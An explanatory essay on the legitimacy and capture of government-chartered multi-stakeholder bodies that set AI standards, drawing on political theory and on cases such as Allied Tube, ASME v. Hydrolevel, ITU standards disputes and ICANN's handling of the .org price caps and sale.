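# Legitimacy and capture of government-chartered multi-stakeholder bodies that set AI standards or evaluations

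## What are government-chartered multi-stakeholder bodies, and when are they legitimate?

A multi-stakeholder body is an organisation or standing process in which companies, experts, civil society groups and often officials share decision-making. Some write technical rules, some test products against rules, and a few police a whole industry. On its own, such a body can bind only those who choose to follow it. A government changes that by chartering the body, which means creating it or giving its output public effect through a statute, designation, contract, formal request or convening. The European Union and California are now building chartered bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and there are proposals for a US federal one.

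Charters come in roughly four forms:

- A statute can allow an agency to designate a private body for a public job. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, holds its position this way.
- A government can send a formal request to a standards organisation that already exists, as the European Commission did when it asked for harmonised standards under the EU's AI Act. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a legal presumption that it obeys the matching law.
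- A government can sign a contract or memorandum. The US Commerce Department did so in 1998 with ICANN, the corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names.
- A government can convene a negotiation. In 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the Commerce Department, brought companies and privacy advocates together to draft a code of conduct for commercial facial recognition.

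The public effect of these arrangements varies a good deal. FINRA can bar a broker from the securities business, whereas a voluntary code does not bind a company that never signed up to it.

### Writing, testing, accrediting and certifying

Chartered bodies do four different jobs, and the power to do harm or to shut someone out differs from one to the next.

A standard is a written specification of what a product, process or test must satisfy. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), a chapter of the agency's report on AI accountability, distinguishes requirements, which use "shall", from guidelines, which use "should" or "may". Some standards set out how to measure a risk without saying what level is unacceptable. A company can fully comply with such a standard and still run risks that most people would reject, so in NTIA's view separate law has to set the norms. The people who write a standard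 affect every firm in the market, including those without a seat on the body that wrote it. If they set a safety threshold too low, the public bears the risk, and if they make compliance needlessly expensive, small competitors drop out.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Its direct reach is narrower than a standard's, usually one system at a time, but the evaluator chooses what to look for, and a badly chosen test can miss the danger altogether. Governments sometimes run evaluations themselves. Since 2002 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested the accuracy of private vendors' facial recognition software, and NTIA credits that work with exposing differences in accuracy by race and gender in many of the algorithms.

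The *Glossary* of StandardsPortal, an American reference site, defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that a body is competent to carry out specific assessment tasks, such as inspection, testing or certification. An accreditor may never look at a product, but it decides whose tests count. It can accept an evaluator that is lenient with clients, or exclude a troublesome one by setting conditions that only large firms can meet. California will make a similar decision when it designates independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess AI systems and models under its 2026 law SB 813.

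Certification is the last step. *Conformity assessment*, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates itself. It notes that the law or a contract makes certification compulsory in some industries. In those industries, a refusal keeps a product off the market.

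A fault early in this chain affects the later steps. If a standard's threshold is too lenient, even an honest and careful certifier will issue worthless certificates. Having many independent certifiers is therefore little reassurance about an industry if a single interest wrote the standard.

### Why governments delegate

The most obvious reason to involve industry is expertise, since engineers who build a system tend to know where it fails. In the consultation behind NTIA's chapter, the research organisation GovAI pointed out that only a few people and organisations could audit the most advanced models, and many such people work for the companies that build them. NIST's long record with facial recognition shows that a government can also build this expertise in-house, given time and a budget. Expertise is therefore a reason to consult industry, but only sometimes a reason to let it decide.

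Speed is a fairly weak reason to leave standards to a committee. A committee can revise a technical annex without waiting for a legislature, but ISO and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), usually take about three years to get from a proposal to a published standard. NTIA also doubted that formal processes alone would deliver AI standards fast enough.

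Companies pay the engineers they send to committees, and some industries, such as stockbroking, pay for their own overseer, which saves taxpayers money. But charities and academics have no company with a product at stake to pay for their time. Even reading the finished standards can be expensive. NTIA added up the prices of the ISO, IEC and IEEE standards that people cited in its consultation, and the total was more than $1,700.

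The fourth reason is reach, since a Californian or European statute has limited force abroad, while companies in many countries can adopt the same technical standard. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, see international bodies as valuable largely because they supply shared norms and information, which makes coordination easier. A company that sells one AI system in thirty countries would rather test it once, and the regulators in those countries would probably prefer that too.

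These are good reasons to bring companies in, and it would be hard to write a workable AI standard without their help. But they all assume that the work is technical, and often it is only partly so. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, gave NTIA the example of a standard for auditing bias, which may have to state how much a system's performance can vary across race or gender before the auditor calls it biased. Engineers can measure the variation, but engineering can't settle how much of it a society should accept. NTIA observed that standards organisations hesitate to decide such matters and may not be equipped to. If a standards committee sets the limit anyway, people disadvantaged by it will question the committee's right to do so.

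### What makes such a body legitimate

Legitimacy has two senses. In the descriptive sense, a body is legitimate if people accept its right to make rules for others, which a survey can measure. The sociologist Max Weber used the word this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) lists the three sources of belief in legitimacy that he named: long tradition, faith in particular leaders, and trust in the legality of the rules. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to make rules, whatever people think, so that they have good reason to accept it.

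Buchanan and Keohane call the reason to follow a legitimate body's rules "content-independent", meaning that it holds whether or not one has checked that a given rule is good. A software firm defers to a committee in this way when it follows a testing standard without judging each clause for itself. Joseph Raz proposed a condition for such deference that suits technical bodies rather well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, people should obey an authority if following its directives would serve the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgment would. A hospital that buys diagnostic software already has strong reason not to harm patients, so if a competent committee's test protocol serves that aim better than the hospital's own improvised checks, the hospital should use the protocol.

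Raz's condition applies more clearly to the hospital, which follows the standard, than to the patient, who doesn't follow it but lives with the outcome. This matters for AI because many of the people a standard affects will never read it. Buchanan and Keohane also require a legitimate body to give outsiders within its field of operation a reason to support it, or at least not to obstruct it.

A charter from an elected government is a good start toward legitimacy, but it leaves most of the question open. Buchanan and Keohane deny that the consent of states is enough to make an international institution legitimate, partly because many of the consenting states are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights. That objection has much less force against a body created by a Californian or European statute. But even a democratic legislature adopts a charter at one moment, usually in broad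 terms, and the body goes on to make hundreds of detailed choices that no legislator foresaw.

Legitimacy is also a lower standard than justice. People who disagree about the ideal body may still need a working one, and Buchanan and Keohane warn that if everyone withholds support until an institution matches their own ideal, there will be no institution. A flawed body should be reformed if it is legitimate and rejected or replaced if it is not. Much of the argument over particular bodies depends on whether a critic considers the body legitimate but flawed, or illegitimate.

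Political scientists who study the EU divide the grounds of legitimacy into three. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls them input, output and throughput legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from participation and from responsiveness to citizens. Output legitimacy comes from results that serve the people affected. Throughput legitimacy comes from the quality of the process in between, which Schmidt judges by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness. She argues that good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation can make up for poor results. Even the most careful process cannot make up for missing participation or poor results, but a corrupt or biased one can discredit both participation and results that are good. Her example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999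 over nepotism and abusive contracting, a scandal that obscured its achievements on EU enlargement.

Schmidt ties input legitimacy to elections and counts openness to interest groups as throughput. This scheme needs some adjustment for a standards committee, which nobody elects. The committee's input legitimacy has to come from who holds the seats, plus whatever the elected government passes on through the charter. Seats are a poor substitute for votes, since a consumer group speaks for consumers who never chose it.

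Suppose that a chartered committee writes a test for AI tools that rank job applicants. Five vendors and two statisticians draft it in private. The test catches most of the tools that wrongly mark down older applicants, and employers stop buying them. The committee does well on output. It fails on input because no member spoke for applicants, and it does little better on throughput because applicants have no minutes to read if they want to know why the test tolerates as large a gap between age groups as it does. Such closed drafting is realistic. NTIA found that only members and people with access through a national standards body could see the draft of at least one international AI assurance standard, on assessing the impact of AI systems. A committee that represented every interest and published every draft online could still produce a test that catches none of the faulty tools.

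Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sees the same gap between performance and acceptance in the history of social media. The platforms let vastly more people publish, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. Abiri, who uses "legitimacy" in the descriptive sense, expects the conflict to return on a larger scale with general-purpose AI, however well the systems behave.

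### What capture is and how to prove it

A body is captured when its decisions consistently favour a narrow interest over the public purpose behind its charter. That interest is most often an industry or the largest firms in it, but a trade union or campaign group could also capture a body.

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), written largely in response to this habit, sets out three things that anyone claiming capture must show. The first is what the public interest required, stated clearly enough that someone else could show the account to be wrong. The second is that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards a special interest. The third is that the special interest acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

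The first step, identifying the public interest, is somewhat easier for a chartered body than for politics at large, because the charter usually states a purpose. In a ProMarket article, Carpenter similarly suggests treating the statutes Congress has passed as one measure of the public interest and looking for regulators' departures from them.

The hiring committee illustrates the test for capture. Suppose its first draft let selection rates differ between age groups by five percentage points, the final text allows fifteen, and the vendors had asked for the looser limit. This could be ordinary influence. Perhaps the vendors showed that with a few hundred test cases, chance alone often produces a gap of more than five points, so the strict limit would have failed fair tools. The change would then serve the purpose of the fairness test, and there would be no departure from it. The change could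 also reflect honest disagreement, since the charter requires only that tools be "fair" and sensible members differ over what fairness permits. Or it could be incompetence, if the committee made a statistical mistake that it would have made without the vendors' involvement. That would be a departure, but not one the vendors caused, and over time such mistakes would probably hurt vendors about as often as they help them. The change is evidence of capture if the looser limit lets biased tools through, the vendors knowingly worked to get it and their work made the difference, and the committee's other decisions show the same pattern.

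The vendors' gains are weak evidence of capture, because almost any rule leaves somebody better off. The economist Roger Noll described this problem, and Carpenter and Moss take it up. One of their examples concerns limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped pressing for changes to the limits once they had complied, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier against newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the general difficulty of changing American law, or public support for the limits could explain the rule's stability just as well. An industry nearly always has a motive for capture, so motive alone doesn't prove it either.

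This standard is hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market, comes closest among American cases, but even there they say the industry's causal role is hard to prove. They concede that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases. They are most likely to miss what James Kwak, a contributor to their volume, calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's assumptions and vocabulary until they can hardly think about the problem in any other way. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms deliberately set out to cause it.

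Companies hold seats in a multi-stakeholder body by design, so the minutes may already show that they pushed for a change. It is harder to show that their push decided the outcome when a dozen members all consented, and that the companies knew the change ran against the body's purpose. A government should demand proof of capture before accusing anyone or abolishing anything, but it probably shouldn't wait for that proof to add a safeguard that imposes little burden, which can be worth doing on much weaker evidence.

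Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the compromised regulation than with none, and strong when the public would be better off if the government scrapped or wholly replaced that regulation. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common, which is an argument for repairing captured regulation more often than scrapping it. Older writers worried mainly about capture that produces rules to keep competitors out, but Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. In AI, capture could produce a safety test that only the richest developers can afford, or one so lenient that every model passes.

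None of this corresponds very closely to public trust. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor for a government supervision of railroads", while the supervision itself was almost entirely nominal. Carpenter and Moss rightly caution that the letter records one interested man's view and does not prove that the railroads captured the commission. But it does describe how a body could be both captured and trusted, and why an industry might benefit from that trust, since it can point to the regulator when critics complain.

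A committee can also act honestly and still be distrusted. If the vendors on the hiring committee had argued honestly and the looser figure were correct, an outsider would still see five vendors meeting in private and adopting a rule that suited them, and might reasonably suspect self-dealing. Buchanan and Keohane note that once people widely believe an institution falls short, it can lose the coordinated support it depends on. In this case, employers may go back to choosing hiring tools with no common test.

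## How can one interest control a body that has many seats?

A company rarely needs a majority to get its way in a multi-stakeholder body. It may be one of the few members that can afford to keep attending meetings, hold just enough votes to block a rule, or employ the person who writes the first draft. Most of these methods are legal, and several are hard to distinguish from ordinary committee work.

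### Why companies attend and users stay away

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises the standard explanation, which comes from the economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler. Olson argued in 1965 that a cost spread thinly across the voting public does not motivate voters enough to compete with an industry that has a narrow interest in the outcome. Stigler went further in 1971, concluding that an industry usually obtains the regulation it lives under and that this regulation mainly serves the industry.

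Suppose a committee is writing a safety standard for AI assistants. A weak version would be worth $100 million to each of four firms but would cost each of 300 million users $2 in errors and wasted time. The firms would gain $400 million and the users would lose $600 million, leaving society $200 million worse off. Suppose a seat on the committee costs $200,000 a year in salary and travel. If the work takes three years, which is about usual at ISO, the seat would cost $600,000.

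For a firm, the seat pays for itself if it raises the chance of the weak version by more than 0.6 percentage points. A user who took a seat would spend $600,000 to protect $2. The users could split the cost at a fifth of a cent each, but those who pay nothing get the same protection, so most will leave it to others. A consumer group could fund a single seat by persuading one user in a thousand to give $2.

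Each firm is also tempted to let the others pay, but this matters much less when there are so few firms. Seven seats for three years would cost $4.2 million, and one firm with $100 million at stake could sensibly pay for all seven alone.

This explains well why committees fill up with company engineers, but Stigler concludes more than the arithmetic supports. The example assumes that all four firms want the same thing, which is often false, and that nobody else will pay to represent the users, though foundations and governments sometimes do. Dickinson uses the theory to argue that legislatures should mostly avoid new technology laws and leave disputes to courts applying long-standing general law. But users would be at the same disadvantage in court, since hardly anyone sues over $2.

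### How seven members out of twenty can stop a rule

Suppose the committee has 20 members and needs two thirds of them to adopt a text. That takes 14 votes, so seven members can block a text by voting against it. The four firms already have a seat each, and they could get the other three votes from a trade association, a supplier and a consultant who works for them. Together, these seven could block a strict standard even if the other 13 members all supported it.

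The number of votes needed to block depends on the voting rule. For 20 members who all vote:

| Rule | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 11 | 10 |
| Two thirds | 14 | 7 |
| Three quarters | 15 | 6 |
| Unanimity | 20 | 1 |

The firms' seven votes can't adopt the weak standard, which also needs 14 votes. But if no standard exists yet, deadlock lets them carry on as before, so blocking may be all they want. The other 13 members know this and may well decide that a weak standard is better than none. The committee would then adopt the firms' preferred text by a large majority, and an outsider reading the result would see no sign of a veto.

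A high voting threshold makes it harder for a group of firms to capture a body by pushing through a rule that shuts out a competitor, but easier for them to capture it by blocking a rule that would constrain them. Many standards organisations work by "consensus" instead of a fixed count, so much depends on how many objections the chair thinks are enough to end the discussion.

### Packing a meeting: Allied Tube v. Indian Head

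In 1980 American steel companies took control of a vote at the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organisation with more than 31,500 members from industry, labour, academia, insurance, medicine, firefighting and government. The NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, which 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted word for word and 19 more states had adopted with minor changes. Many insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories also relied on the Code, so a product not approved under it was hard to sell even where no law banned it.

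The Code allowed builders to run electrical wires through steel tubing, called conduit. Indian Head made plastic conduit and proposed adding it to the 1981 edition. One of the NFPA's professional panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, then met with other steel interests, and they agreed to pack the meeting with new members whose only job was to vote against the proposal.

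The steel group recruited 230 people. Allied alone brought in 155, including employees from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The group spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, more than $430 per person. At the meeting, its leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. Few recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

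Only 784 members voted on the matter, fewer than one in 40. At that turnout, an interest can win with recruits who make up less than 1% of the membership. The expert panel's approval made no difference. A balance rule, which limits the share of seats or votes any one interest can hold, would have had to cover the annual meeting as well as the panel.

Indian Head appealed to the NFPA's board, which refused to help because the steel companies had circumvented the association's rules without violating them. Indian Head then sued under antitrust law. The jury agreed that Allied had broken no NFPA rule but found that it had "subverted" the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade. It awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples. The award covered only the sales Indian Head lost because the Code left its product out, not the harm done when governments adopted the Code into law.

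American antitrust law lets competitors lobby a government together, even for a law that hurts a rival. The trial judge thought the NFPA was close enough to a legislature for this protection to apply, and set the verdict aside. The appeals court disagreed, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Allied had gone beyond persuading an independent decision-maker, since it had organised the votes that made the decision. Obeying the association's rules was not a sufficient defence, because those rules might lack safeguards against members with money at stake. Allied's lawyer conceded that the protection would not apply if the NFPA had a rule giving steel manufacturers a veto over the Code. Seven coordinated votes out of 20 come fairly close to such a veto in practice, even without a written rule.

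The case easily meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Allied admitted that it had conspired to exclude the product, and the margin was only four votes, so the recruits almost certainly decided the outcome. It is harder to show that the decision went against the public interest. The fear that burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise buildings had a scientific basis, and the jury found that Allied acted partly because it genuinely believed plastic was unsafe. The NFPA later allowed plastic conduit in buildings of fewer than three storeys in its 1984 Code, and in all buildings in 1987. This suggests the full exclusion was too broad, although better evidence may have emerged in the meantime.

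Indian Head had reason to sue because its losses were large and fell on one company. A builder who might have saved a little on each job had no such reason. If every conduit maker had wanted the same bad rule, probably no one would have sued, and the public would know much less about how the vote went.

### Writing the draft and answering the questions: ASME v. Hydrolevel

An interest that would need hundreds of people to pack a meeting may need only one or two if it controls the drafting, because most members of a large organisation never see most of what it issues. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members when its dispute with a small manufacturer reached the U.S. Supreme Court in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982). Volunteers from industry and government did much of its work. Its codes were advisory,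 but many federal regulations and state and local laws incorporated them.

The dispute concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti Competitive Behavior the Hydrolevel Case* (2011) describes how it began. In 1971 Hydrolevel, a newcomer, won a major customer from the market leader, McDonnell & Miller. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting the fuel, so that surges and bubbles did not trigger it. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that drafted interpretations of the relevant part of the boiler code. He and his colleagues arranged to meet the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin.

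After that meeting, McDonnell & Miller wrote to ASME to ask what the code required. An ASME official passed the letter to Hardin, who replied in April 1971 that a low-water cutoff must operate immediately. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to persuade customers that a device with a delay was unsafe, although it neither named Hydrolevel's device nor called it dangerous. Hydrolevel learned of the reply from a former customer in early 1972 and asked ASME to correct it. The full subcommittee, which James chaired by then, met and confirmed part of the original interpretation.

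The company helped choose the question, discussed it with the person who would answer it, and then presented the answer to customers as ASME's opinion. The wording of the code stayed the same. A voting rule would not have stopped this, because no one voted until Hydrolevel complained.

When Hydrolevel sued, the Supreme Court held ASME itself liable under antitrust law because its members had acted with its apparent authority, meaning that outsiders could reasonably take them to be acting for ASME. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* in the Allied Tube case quotes the Court's warning that standards organisations can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity". The ruling against ASME gave such organisations a financial reason to watch what their volunteers do in their name. It is less useful against a chair who puts a difficult clause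 last on the agenda, or a drafter who picks the starting number for a safety threshold. Either may shape the outcome just as much without doing anything a court would punish.

### Information, money and careers

A committee can also depend on an industry for its facts. Suppose the four firms say a strict test would delay every new AI assistant by six months. Only the firms have the engineering records, so the other members may suspect exaggeration but can't tell whether the true figure is five months or one. The firms don't have to lie, because they can present only the studies that help them.

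Governments that rely on the committee may be no better informed. Allied argued in its defence that state and local governments lacked the resources or technical expertise to second-guess the Code, so the NFPA was the best place to influence the law. The Supreme Court thought this argument had some force but ruled against Allied. The argument implies that a government's power to reject a standard is a weak safeguard if nobody in the government can tell when to use it.

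Funding can also give one interest control, though more slowly. A firm that pays $500,000 of a standards body's $4 million budget can cut that budget by an eighth by leaving. The director may therefore avoid projects that would annoy the firm, without the firm ever having to make a threat. *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) cites critics who make this complaint about the United Nations and similar organisations. They say these organisations came to depend on private funding partly because governments failed to pay their ordinary contributions.

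Career prospects can have a similar effect. A technical officer who hopes to work for one of the firms later has a reason to seem sensible to its managers, and in a small field most of the good jobs may be at the companies whose products the officer assesses. Delimatsis and colleagues also describe company employees attending as part of a government's delegation, so that a seat that appears to represent the government partly represents a company.

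The evidence for these last two mechanisms is thinner than for packing or drafting. The critics' complaints about UN bodies are accusations, and a decision that favours a funder may have been right on its merits. A future employer's influence is even harder to prove, because it can work without anyone asking for anything. This doesn't mean the two mechanisms matter less, because they also leave fewer traces than packing does.

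### Taking the matter to a friendlier body

An interest that can't win in one body can try another. In September 2019 Huawei, two other Chinese telecoms companies and a Chinese ministry asked the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) to study a replacement for the protocols that carry internet traffic. The ITU is a UN agency whose members are 193 states and some 900 companies, universities and other organisations. Engineers normally develop internet protocols at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is open to anyone. European and North American companies are strong there. ITU standards often become policy in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Asia, so a company whose proposal becomes an ITU standard can gain a commercial advantage in many countries.

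The Chinese side pushed hard for the proposal. About 100 Chinese participants joined a single meeting in December 2020, and Burundi spoke in support on behalf of ten African countries. Delimatsis and colleagues report that every EU member state opposed it, along with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. The study group reached no consensus at its next full meeting, and the discussion ended.

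China Telecom also proposed an ITU standard for facial recognition in video surveillance. China wanted it to go through the ITU's alternative approval process, while the European Commission insisted on the traditional one, which applies to standards with policy implications. A China Telecom employee chaired one of the meetings at which the company pressed the proposal. The attempt failed too, at least for the time being.

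Moving to the ITU got the companies a hearing, a friendly chair and new allies, but not the standards. The need for consensus worked in favour of openness here, because decisions did not depend on counting votes, so even a hundred extra participants could not have outvoted an objection. The opponents had interests of their own. Delimatsis and colleagues point out that Western countries had long used such organisations to spread their own norms, and often worked closely with their own companies. Earlier research they cite found that the key to success in international standard-setting is for a country's government and firms to "speak with a single voice", which China's system makes easier.

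### Industry as the source of competence

Justice Byron White, who dissented in Allied Tube, thought the decision would damage the organisations it was meant to protect. He said legislatures trust these codes because the people who write them understand the products, and are mostly those who design, make, sell and use them. He also worried that a steel company that argued in good faith that plastic conduit was dangerous, and won, could face a jury and be liable for triple damages, and that fewer experts would then take part.

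The majority replied that companies remained free to present accurate scientific evidence and argue for it vigorously, but risked liability for "stacking" the body with voters who shared their economic interest. This distinction settles the case of the 230 recruits, who contributed no expertise. It is less helpful for an ordinary committee of 20, where the engineer who explains the evidence usually also votes on it.

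Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make the broader case for private AI standards, arguing that people close to a technology can write more workable rules and revise them faster as it changes. They concede that the people with the deepest expertise often have interests that diverge from the public's, while those best placed to represent society's values tend to lack the technical knowledge to write effective rules. They respond that private standards should be compared with regulation as it actually exists, and that better design can keep capture manageable. The comparison is fair, since a regulator would also need the companies' data and may have fewer people who understand it. But a regulator could have the legal power to demand documents, which a volunteer committee lacks.

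The argument from competence is strongest when companies and users want roughly the same result. Phone makers and their customers both want calls to connect across networks, so a committee full of phone engineers will probably write a decent compatibility standard. The argument is weaker for a safety threshold, where every company may save money from a limit that is too loose. Disagreement among companies helps there. Steel makers had a strong incentive to publicise the fumes from burning plastic, and Indian Head had one to publicise the advantages of its product, so a panel that heard both would have learned a lot. If all the firms want the same loose limit, nobody with access to the data has a reason to reveal that the limit is too loose.

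Someone with no stake in the answer also has to be able to check the experts' judgment. James and Hardin were real experts, and their standing made the letter so damaging to Hydrolevel. An engineer from outside the trade who reviewed the letter before ASME sent it might have asked whether the code really ruled out a short delay. Some outsiders, such as a boiler insurer's engineers, have both the knowledge and a strong interest in safety, since the insurer pays when a boiler explodes. They ought to be good members of a boiler committee, though their presence doesn't guarantee an impartial review, as Hardin himself was an executive at a boiler insurance company.

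## What happened at ICANN and in the US facial recognition talks?

The NFPA's open membership let in the steel companies' 230 recruits, so openness did not protect it. The US Commerce Department still relied heavily on openness in two later bodies, ICANN and the facial recognition talks that began in 2014. In both, companies got an outcome that most of the participating outsiders had opposed. The privacy groups in the facial recognition talks could then only leave, whereas ICANN's critics could go to a panel of arbitrators.

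### Who runs ICANN

ICANN decides which endings, such as .org or .info, exist on the ordinary internet and who may run them. In their ruling, *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel*, the arbitrators Hendrix, Kim and Siefarth (2022) explain that an operator needs a licence from ICANN before the public can reach its ending. These operators, called registries, sell names wholesale to registrars, which sell them to the public.

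ICANN's founders incorporated it as a California nonprofit on 30 September 1998, and it signed its memorandum with the Commerce Department that November. Until then, a single company, Network Solutions, had run all three domain endings open to general use (.com, .net and .org), and NTIA had required limits on its prices.

Under ICANN's bylaws, policy should come from the "bottom up", with businesses, civil society groups, engineers, academics and ordinary users taking part and governments advising. The board has 16 voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight, the constituent groups choose seven, and the president holds the last seat. A paid staff carries out the board's policies.

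The Commerce Department also had a contract under which ICANN managed the master list of endings, and it let that contract expire on 1 October 2016. Many other governments disliked one country having that role. But the contract had also served as a public backstop, meaning a government's power to overrule a private body, because the department could have given the work to someone else. ICANN rewrote its bylaws to make up for the loss of this backstop. An association of its constituent groups, called the Empowered Community, can now reject budgets, remove directors and take ICANN to independent arbitrators. If it wins in arbitration, the board must comply within 30 days. Individual companies had been able to bring such cases since 2002, and the new bylaws described the arbitrators' decisions as final and binding.

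### How .org lost its price caps

The Public Interest Registry (PIR), a nonprofit that belongs to the nonprofit Internet Society, runs .org, which many charities use. PIR's 2013 contract capped the wholesale price of a name at $8.25 and let it rise by no more than 10% a year. The contract was due to expire in June 2019. According to notes from an ICANN staff meeting six months earlier, the .org, .info and .biz registries "want to move to base agreements (without price caps)". The base agreement was the standard contract for more than 1,200 newer domain endings.

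The stakes were uneven in the way Olson described. There are roughly ten million .org names, so raising the annual price by $1 would bring PIR about $10 million a year and cost a charity with one name $1.

ICANN had tried to drop the caps in 2006, but restored them after receiving more than 2,000 comments from over 1,000 people and organisations, many of them hostile. In March 2019 it asked for comments on the same idea. ICANN's *Second quarter 2019 Archives by date* (2019) holds 3,326 messages about .org alone, whereas the 2013 renewal, which kept the caps, had drawn one. California's attorney general later wrote that over 3,000 comments opposed the change and six supported it, in a letter quoted by IP Twins (2020). The Internet Commerce Association, a trade group for domain-name investors, counted 98.1% against, according to CircleID (2020).

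These figures overstate how many people had thought about the issue. Hendrix and colleagues note that most of the comments appear to have come from a template written by the same trade group, whose members would pay more to hold their names if prices rose. Murphy (2019) reported in *.org price cap complaints more like "spam" says Ombudsman* that ICANN's ombudsman called many of the comments "more akin to spam". But not everyone used the template. The Internet Commerce Association's *Selected Public Comments submitted in response to the Proposed Renewal* includes a joint objection from NPR, the YMCA, AARP and other large nonprofits. Another association, which represents more than 7,400 executives of trade and professional bodies, made an argument that deserves an answer however many people copy it: some companies had paid millions of dollars for the newer domain endings, while PIR merely looked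 after an old one.

ICANN answered the comments with almost the same explanation it had published before they arrived, saying that the standard contract would treat registries equitably and suited a mature market. Its staff renewed the contract without caps on 30 June 2019, and the board never voted. The directors had discussed the caps at two private workshops, in January and June, but nobody took minutes.

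### How the sale of .org failed

On 13 November 2019, less than five months later, the Internet Society announced it was selling PIR to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. Ethos was to pay $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*) and planned to turn PIR into a for-profit company. A buyer would probably pay more for a registry that could raise its prices freely, so critics had reason to suspect a connection, but the timing alone does not show that ICANN removed the caps to help a sale.

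The sale needed ICANN's consent under PIR's contract. In January 2020, the office of California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, asked ICANN for information (ICANN, 2020), which it could do because it supervises charitable organisations in the state, including ICANN. On 15 April, the day before the board was due to discuss the sale, Becerra urged ICANN to reject it, and ICANN postponed the decision. EPIC's *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects* (2020) quotes the privacy group's president, Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of PIR, who called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process".

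ICANN's board refused consent on 30 April. In *Ethos/PIR decision*, ICANN's chair, Botterman (2020), told Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who had favoured the sale, that the deal created "unacceptable uncertainty" about the future of the third-largest registry of its kind. One worry was the $360 million of debt that PIR would have taken on, The Verge Today reported. Ethos said the refusal set a dangerous precedent for the industry.

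It is hard to tell how much Becerra's letter mattered, and the board might have refused the sale without it. TheDomains (2020) reprinted the board's list of what it considered, which includes his letter, hundreds of pages of answers from the parties and more than 30 letters from others. But approving the sale would have meant defying the official who supervises ICANN, and he had no seat in its multi-stakeholder system. Although federal oversight had ended in 2016, state oversight remained because ICANN happens to be a Californian charity.

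### What the review panels decided

Namecheap, a registrar that manages more than 10 million domain names, challenged the removal of the caps before an independent panel in February 2020. Like Indian Head, it had a commercial reason to complain, because it buys names at the wholesale price. ICANN and Namecheap each chose one arbitrator, and those two agreed on a chair.

In December 2022 the panel ruled that ICANN had broken its bylaws in two main ways. It had not explained why it rejected the most important objections, and its staff had made a decision that belonged to the board. Internal documents supported the second finding. One draft timetable set aside 10 June 2019 for "Board Approval", and a manager told one of the registries that the January workshop had given staff the "all clear" on price caps. ICANN withheld so much else as confidential legal advice that the panel found "virtually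 no documentary record" of ICANN's deliberations.

The panel also doubted some of ICANN's reasoning. ICANN relied on a 2009 analysis in which the economist Dennis Carlton concluded that the newer domain endings did not need price caps. But he reached that conclusion partly because the existing caps on the big older endings would limit what newcomers could charge, so his analysis was a poor reason to remove those caps.

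Namecheap lost on other points. The panel did not question ICANN's good faith, found no unfair discrimination between registries, and declined to say whether the caps should have stayed.

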